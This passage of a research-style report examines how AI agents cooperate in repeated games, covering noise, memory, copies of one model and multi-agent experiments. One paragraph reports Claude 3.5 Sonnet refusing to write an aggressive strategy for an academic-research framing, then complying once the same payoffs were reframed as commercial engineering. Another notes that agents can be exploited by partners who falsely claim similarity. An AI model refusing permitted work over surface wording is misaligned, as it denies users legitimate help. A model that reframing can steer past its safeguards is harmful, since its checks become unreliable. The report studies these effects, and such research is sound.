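| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
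| Reputation, with the partner's own history | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition works much better once selection has removed the models that cooperate poorly, so its initial score of 0.59 depends on the mix of partners as well as on repetition itself. Each combination of models ran only three times, and the margins of error for repetition and mediation overlap, so the difference between them is uncertain.

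Reputation did worst of the four mechanisms. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history, so they had little reason to build a good record. This is a problem for agents that often change partners.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, changing w between 0.7 and 0.9 or the visible history between two and four rounds made little difference. With these payoffs, TFT can deter defection if w is at least 1/2, and it needs to remember only one round. TFT could therefore work in every condition tested, and the test does not show what would happen if matches were shorter or the models could not see any history. Payne and Alloui-Cros found a large effect when they reduced w to 0.25, though only Gemini adapted to the change.

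### What sets noise and w for a deployed agent

None of these studies measured deployed AI agents' error rate or their chance of meeting the same partner again, so this part is inferred from the theory of the repeated game.

When an agent deals with partners through messages, much of the noise is likely to come from misreading those messages. If a supplier writes that a strike will delay an order, for example, the agent may misjudge whether this is an honest problem or a broken promise. GTFT can restore cooperation after such a perception error, but contrite TFT cannot. WSLS is also a poor choice here, because it is less suited to games in which players take turns, as they usually do when exchanging messages.

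Agents also make execution errors, for example when software fails and a payment does not go through. A record that both sides trust, such as a delivery receipt, would help them agree on what was done. This would make contrition more useful by removing some perception errors, though it would not prevent execution errors.

The chance of meeting again depends partly on the business. A customer may return every week or never. But a later meeting can deter defection only if the agent recognises the partner and remembers what happened. It may fail if it starts each conversation without memory of earlier ones, if old messages no longer fit into the text it can process, or if the partner uses a new account.

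Let r be the chance that the agent recognises the partner at their next meeting and remembers the last one. Suppose the agent follows TFT, cooperates with anyone it does not recognise, and misreads a remembered move with probability ε. In the donation game, a partner who cooperates pays c now and raises the agent's chance of cooperating next time by r(1 − 2ε). Cooperation therefore pays if

w × r × (1 − 2ε) × b ≥ c.

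With b = 3 and c = 1, the minimum values of r are:

| w | No misreading | 10% of moves misread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 83% |

Forgetting has the same effect as generosity. Without misreading, this agent behaves exactly like a GTFT player with q = 1 − r, because it cooperates whenever it forgets a defection. If r is low, an agent that plays strict TFT may already be as forgiving as it can be without encouraging defection.

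A partner that can change its identity at will is a more serious problem, because it can set r to zero. It can then defect at every meeting, gain b each time and return under a new name. The agent could protect itself by defecting first against strangers, but two agents that do this and then follow TFT will never cooperate.

Developers can raise r by giving agents lasting memories and by requiring partners to prove their identity. Where that is impractical, mediation and contracts may work better because the players don't need to meet again, though someone has to run the mediator or enforce the payments.

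### How well these games predict deployment

Critics often object that matrix games, in which a table lists the payoff for each combination of moves, are too simple to predict how deployed agents will behave. Real agents seldom choose between two labelled moves with known payoffs, and they may not recognise that they face a dilemma. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that the results may not extend to games with more players or unequal positions.

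The experiments give this objection some support. Willis and colleagues described the game to some models as a practical situation, such as a trade negotiation, without using the language of game theory. The models still produced familiar strategies from game theory. Willis and colleagues take this as a sign that agents will reason in the same way about real situations. But the descriptions may have been so close to the prisoner's dilemma that the models recognised a textbook problem.

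Small changes in the description also affected the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academic researchers sharing their findings, but stopped refusing when Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering with the same payoff structure. This result and the effect of the self-criticism prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6 are good evidence that a cooperation rate from one experiment will not carry over to a deployed agent with different instructions.

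The objection applies less to the general effects of the environment. Matrix games let researchers change the noise, w or the partners while keeping everything else the same, which is rarely possible in deployment. In both strategy-writing studies, noise made it easier for aggressive strategies to take over an even mix with every language model tested. Mathematical models of TFT, which involve no language models, explain why mistakes damage cooperation. Frequent misunderstandings will therefore probably also hurt cooperation between deployed agents that retaliate strictly, but these results do not show by how much.

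The effect of w is less certain for language models. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating at w = 0.25, even though it would have earned more by defecting. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent will adapt its behaviour to how long its relationships last. Testing the agent with its actual instructions, realistic messages and partners who sometimes defect would be more informative than testing it in a standard matrix game.

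## When most partners are copies of the same agent

If thousands of customers use the same AI agent to bargain for them, many of that agent's partners will be copies of it. A developer who chooses the agent's rule then also chooses the rule that most of its partners follow. A rule's score against itself has little effect on its total score in a tournament with dozens of different programs, but it can determine which rule is best when most partners are copies.

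### How the best rule depends on the share of copies

Suppose a share s of an agent's partners are copies and the rest always defect. The agent's average is s times its score against a copy plus 1 − s times its score against ALLD. With Axelrod's payoffs, a very long game, rare execution errors and q = 1/3 for GTFT, this gives

TFT: 2.25s + (1 − s) = 1 + 1.25s

GTFT: 3s + (2/3)(1 − s) = 2/3 + (7/3)s

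WSLS: 3s + (1/2)(1 − s) = 1/2 + 2.5s.

TFT earns more than GTFT if 1/3 > (13/12)s, where s is the share of partners who are copies, so s must be below 4/13, or about 31 per cent. TFT earns more than WSLS if 1/2 > 1.25s, so s must be below 2/5. Above 4/13, GTFT earns more than TFT, and above 2/5, WSLS does too. GTFT earns more than WSLS unless every partner is a copy, in which case they earn the same.

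| Share of copies | TFT | GTFT (q = 1/3) | WSLS | ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 35% | 1.44 | 1.48 | 1.38 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.63 | 1.83 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An agent that always defects (ALLD) averages 1 point whatever share of its partners are copies. GTFT therefore does better than ALLD only if more than one in seven of its partners are copies, and WSLS does better than ALLD only if more than one in five are.

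Mistakes cause the reversal. Without them, two TFT copies would also average 3 points, and no rule in the table would beat TFT at any share. Mistakes take time to lower the scores of TFT copies, so over 200 rounds with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, GTFT overtakes TFT only when roughly three quarters of partners are copies.

When every partner is a copy, ALLC (always cooperate) ties for first place, so being able to retaliate can help an agent only when it meets partners that aren't copies.

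### What outsiders earn among copies

The next table shows what a single outsider averages when everyone else follows one rule.

| Everyone else's rule | What they earn from each other | What a lone ALLD player earns | What a lone ALLC player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2.25 | 1 | 3 |
| GTFT (q = 1/3) | 3 | 2.33 | 3 |
| WSLS | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| ALLC | 3 | 5 | 3 |

A lone defector does worst in a population of TFT players. But a player who always cooperates (ALLC) earns 0.75 more than the TFT players there, so selection would replace TFT with ALLC. GTFT players also earn more than a lone defector, but ALLC can still spread among them by chance and make defection profitable.

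WSLS has the opposite weakness. It keeps ALLC out, but with Axelrod's payoffs it does not reliably keep ALLD out.

How well a strategy does among copies of itself therefore doesn't determine how well it resists outsiders. GTFT, WSLS and ALLC all earn 3 points from their own kind, but a lone defector earns 2.33 points among GTFT players, 3 among WSLS players and 5 among ALLC players. TFT earns the least from its own kind, but defectors also earn the least against it.

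### How copies of a model differ from an evolving population

In an evolving population, a new rule starts out rare and spreads only by earning more or by chance, but copies of a language model can change in other ways. The following points about updates and shared weaknesses in repeated games are inferences from how companies supply these models, not experimental results.

When a company updates the model behind its agents, all of them can change at once. The new rule then doesn't have to pass an invasion threshold, so an update could turn a whole population of defectors into TFT players in a day. A bad rule could take over just as quickly, without having earned more than the rule it replaced. ALLC cannot drift in while all the copies are identical. But a developer who trained the agent to be more agreeable might turn every copy into an unconditional cooperator, and ALLD would then earn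 5 points a round from each.

Copies also share their weaknesses. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for organisations by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), lists six ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. One is "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The guide does not measure how common this is. In a repeated game, someone who found a pattern of defection that one copy failed to punish could use it against every copy.

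Mistakes may coincide too. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, cite a 2025 study by Kim and others, which found that language models' wrong answers are highly correlated. If two copies that have been cooperating both defect by mistake in the same round, the damage depends on their rule:

- Two TFT players keep defecting until there is another mistake. If they always made their mistakes together, they would spend half their time in mutual defection and average 2 points instead of 2.25.
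- Two GTFT players lose an average of 9.6 points between them, compared with 6 from two separate mistakes, because mutual defection is costly and each has to forgive the other.
- Two WSLS players both switch back to cooperation in the next round. They lose 4 points between them, compared with 10 from two separate mistakes.

Shared mistakes would therefore favour WSLS over GTFT. We don't know how often copies would share mistakes in a real exchange, since two agents on opposite sides of a deal usually see different information.

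Correlation between the errors of different pairs also matters. Suppose a thousand pairs of copies each have a 1 per cent chance of misreading a certain kind of message. If their errors are independent, about ten pairs will fall into conflict each time such a message arrives. If their errors are perfectly correlated, all thousand pairs will fall into conflict about one time in a hundred, and none will the rest of the time. The average loss is the same, but correlated errors could disrupt a whole market.

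### Copies do not cooperate automatically

A language model does not necessarily cooperate with copies of itself. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, ran tournaments in which all six players used the same small language model. The prompts gave Axelrod's payoffs and labeled the moves "action a" and "action b". Either player could end a match after any round and move on to the next opponent. Each player had a limited total number of rounds, too few to play every match to its full length.

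In one condition, each player aimed for the highest personal score. In another, two teams of three played only against each other, and each player aimed for the highest team score. In a third, players had both aims and played with their teammates as well as the other team. The table shows how often players cooperated.

| Model | Personal score | Team score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
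| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated on only about a fifth of their moves when they played for themselves, even though every partner was a copy. They cooperated more in the combined condition, with most of the increase between teammates. Tonini and Galke attribute this to repeated interaction combined with competition between groups, as in the model of Efferson and colleagues. But the prompt also told players to help their team, which may explain part of the increase. Players could leave a match in all three conditions, so the experiment does not show whether the option to leave helped or hurt cooperation.

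Larger groups are harder still. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, extended the earlier strategy-writing experiments from pairs to groups of up to 256. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies for each of three games:

- In the public goods game, players can contribute to a fund, which then doubles and pays everyone an equal share.
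- In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common resource game, players choose how heavily to harvest a stock that regrows.

Each game lasted 20 rounds. The strategies could respond to how many players had cooperated in earlier rounds but not to which ones, so they could not retaliate against a particular defector.

Willis and colleagues first tested groups that used only one model's strategies. They measured welfare on a scale from the lowest possible total payoff to the highest. In the public goods game, Gemini's strategies produced good welfare even when all were selfish, while GPT's produced close to the minimum when most were selfish. In the common resource game, Gemini did well in every group of four, but welfare reached only 50 per cent when 64 players all used its collective strategies. A model that works well with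 a few copies of itself may therefore do poorly with many.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each of whom had chosen a model and told it to be either collective or selfish. After every four games, each user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's choice if that user had earned more. The table shows the averages after 2,000 generations.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
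|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini with selfish instructions ended up with 65 per cent of users in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective risk game. Imitation had produced a harmful near-monoculture that nobody had planned.

Part of the effect of group size comes from the payoffs. A player who contributes 1 point to the public good gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so larger groups make free-riding more tempting for any player, human or AI. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk, not as predictions. The results are weak evidence about reciprocity between pairs, where an agent can respond to the partner who defected.

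### When a partner is likely to make the same choice

Two deterministic copies that receive exactly the same information always make the same move, so they either both cooperate or both defect. Philosophers disagree about what each copy should do in a single round. It should cooperate according to evidential decision theory, because its choice is evidence of the other's, but defect according to causal decision theory, because its choice has no effect on the other's and defecting earns more whatever the other does.

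Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extend the evidential argument to partners who are only partly alike. Suppose two players both intend to defect, and one considers cooperating instead. Let m be the chance that the other changes its move in the same way. In the donation game, switching to cooperation costs c and brings an expected mb, so it pays if

m > c/b.

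Suppose two players accept the evidential argument and intend to cooperate. With Axelrod's payoffs, they have no reason to defect if 3 ≥ m + 5(1 − m), or m ≥ 1/2, where m is the probability that one player defects given that the other does. The probability of meeting again, w, has to reach the same value for TFT to deter defection. For such players, similarity can deter defection in a single round, as the prospect of meeting again does in a repeated game.

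Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma where the calculated threshold for cooperation is 50 per cent similarity. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. They then gave each model a percentage, from 0 to 100, for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. Six models never cooperated at 0 per cent and first cooperated every time at somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. When cooperation brought larger benefits, most of the models tested cooperated at lower levels of similarity, as the theory predicts.

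Other models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when the similarity was 80 per cent, and it stopped cooperating as the similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Each figure comes from only ten responses.

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by Za, Panos and Čuhel, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. It found that the models cooperated as much with a "correlated stranger", a different agent whose choices were linked to the model's own, as with a correlated copy. Cooperation depended on whether the model inferred that its partner would choose as it did.

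That may explain why simply telling a model who its partner is has inconsistent effects. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) paired different models in a 20-round public goods game where each player could contribute up to 10 points a round. They told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing itself.

When both models were instructed to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less per round if it was falsely told it was playing itself. When GPT-4o had neutral instructions and Claude Sonnet 4 had selfish ones, the same false information raised their contributions by about 2.1 and 3.0 points, respectively. Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasons. After these changes, all but two of the 36 differences were smaller than 1 point.

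Cooperation based on similarity is also easy to abuse. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated with supposedly similar partners even when Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from dice rolls or coin tosses. Models also tended to overestimate how similar they were to each other. On very difficult exam questions, their answers differed so much that a score based on agreement led them to defect almost every time. When they judged similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations, they recovered about 62 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation.

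An ALLD agent could therefore benefit by claiming to be similar. In a repeated game, a reciprocating agent has some protection, because it can check the claim against the partner's moves.

### The case for uniformity

A developer who uses one rule everywhere has only one rule to test, and partners have only one to learn. Some rules, such as WSLS and contrite TFT, also recover from mistakes better when paired with copies of themselves than with plain TFT. With Axelrod's payoffs and rare mistakes, a population split equally between WSLS and TFT averages about 2.44 points a round, compared with 3 if everyone uses WSLS.

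Predictability is most useful if partners can inspect the rule. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had them predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right about 88 per cent of the time, even without revealing names or comments in the code. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance, so GTFT may be harder to predict from its code than TFT or WSLS.

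Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Before rewriting its program, each copy could read its opponent's previous one. Copies told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single model, and most deployed agents choose their moves through a neural network, which partners cannot read as they would a program.

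Copies of the same agent are also good at settling on the same choice. Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 language models and 301 people to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match another player's answer, and some had to give a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

| Pair | Any valid answer | Aim to match | Aim to differ |
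|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Ballestero and colleagues use "primary monoculture" for the similarity in the first column, where players had no reason to match. Strategic monoculture is the change in similarity when players have a reason to match or differ. Copies matched far more often than people did, which should help agents that need a shared convention, such as how to apologise after a mistake, though the experiment did not test this in a repeated game.

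### The case for variety

Copies are much worse at making different choices. When trying to differ, they still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, and one model, Gemma 3 27B, did so 93 per cent of the time. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made little difference on average. This weakness does no harm in the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, where steady cooperation is better than taking turns. It would matter in tasks where two agents had to choose different suppliers, or in the collective risk game, where the best result is for exactly half the players to contribute.

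Developers can partly solve this problem without using different models. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12 per cent of the time.

Variety among the agents can also reduce what an outsider gains by exploiting a weakness. Suppose that every agent plays GTFT with q = 1/2, which is too generous for Axelrod's payoffs. An outsider that alternates between defection and cooperation averages 3.25 points a round against them, compared with 3 for always cooperating. Against TFT, it averages 2.5. If some of the agents play TFT instead and the outsider cannot tell which, alternating beats always cooperating only if more than two thirds still play GTFT.

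If just over a third of the agents switched to TFT, the outsider would therefore do better to cooperate. Two TFT players would still get stuck in retaliation after a mistake, but only about one pair in nine would be two TFT players, so the agents' average score with each other would fall only slightly, from 3 points to about 2.92. This fits Nowak's argument that a varied mix of rules helps large populations avoid becoming too lenient.

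The protection disappears if outsiders can identify each agent's rule, for instance because each agent announces which company made it. Buying agents from several companies may also add less variety than it seems to. Two different models gave the same answer 37 per cent of the time when they had no reason to match, compared with 14 per cent for two people.
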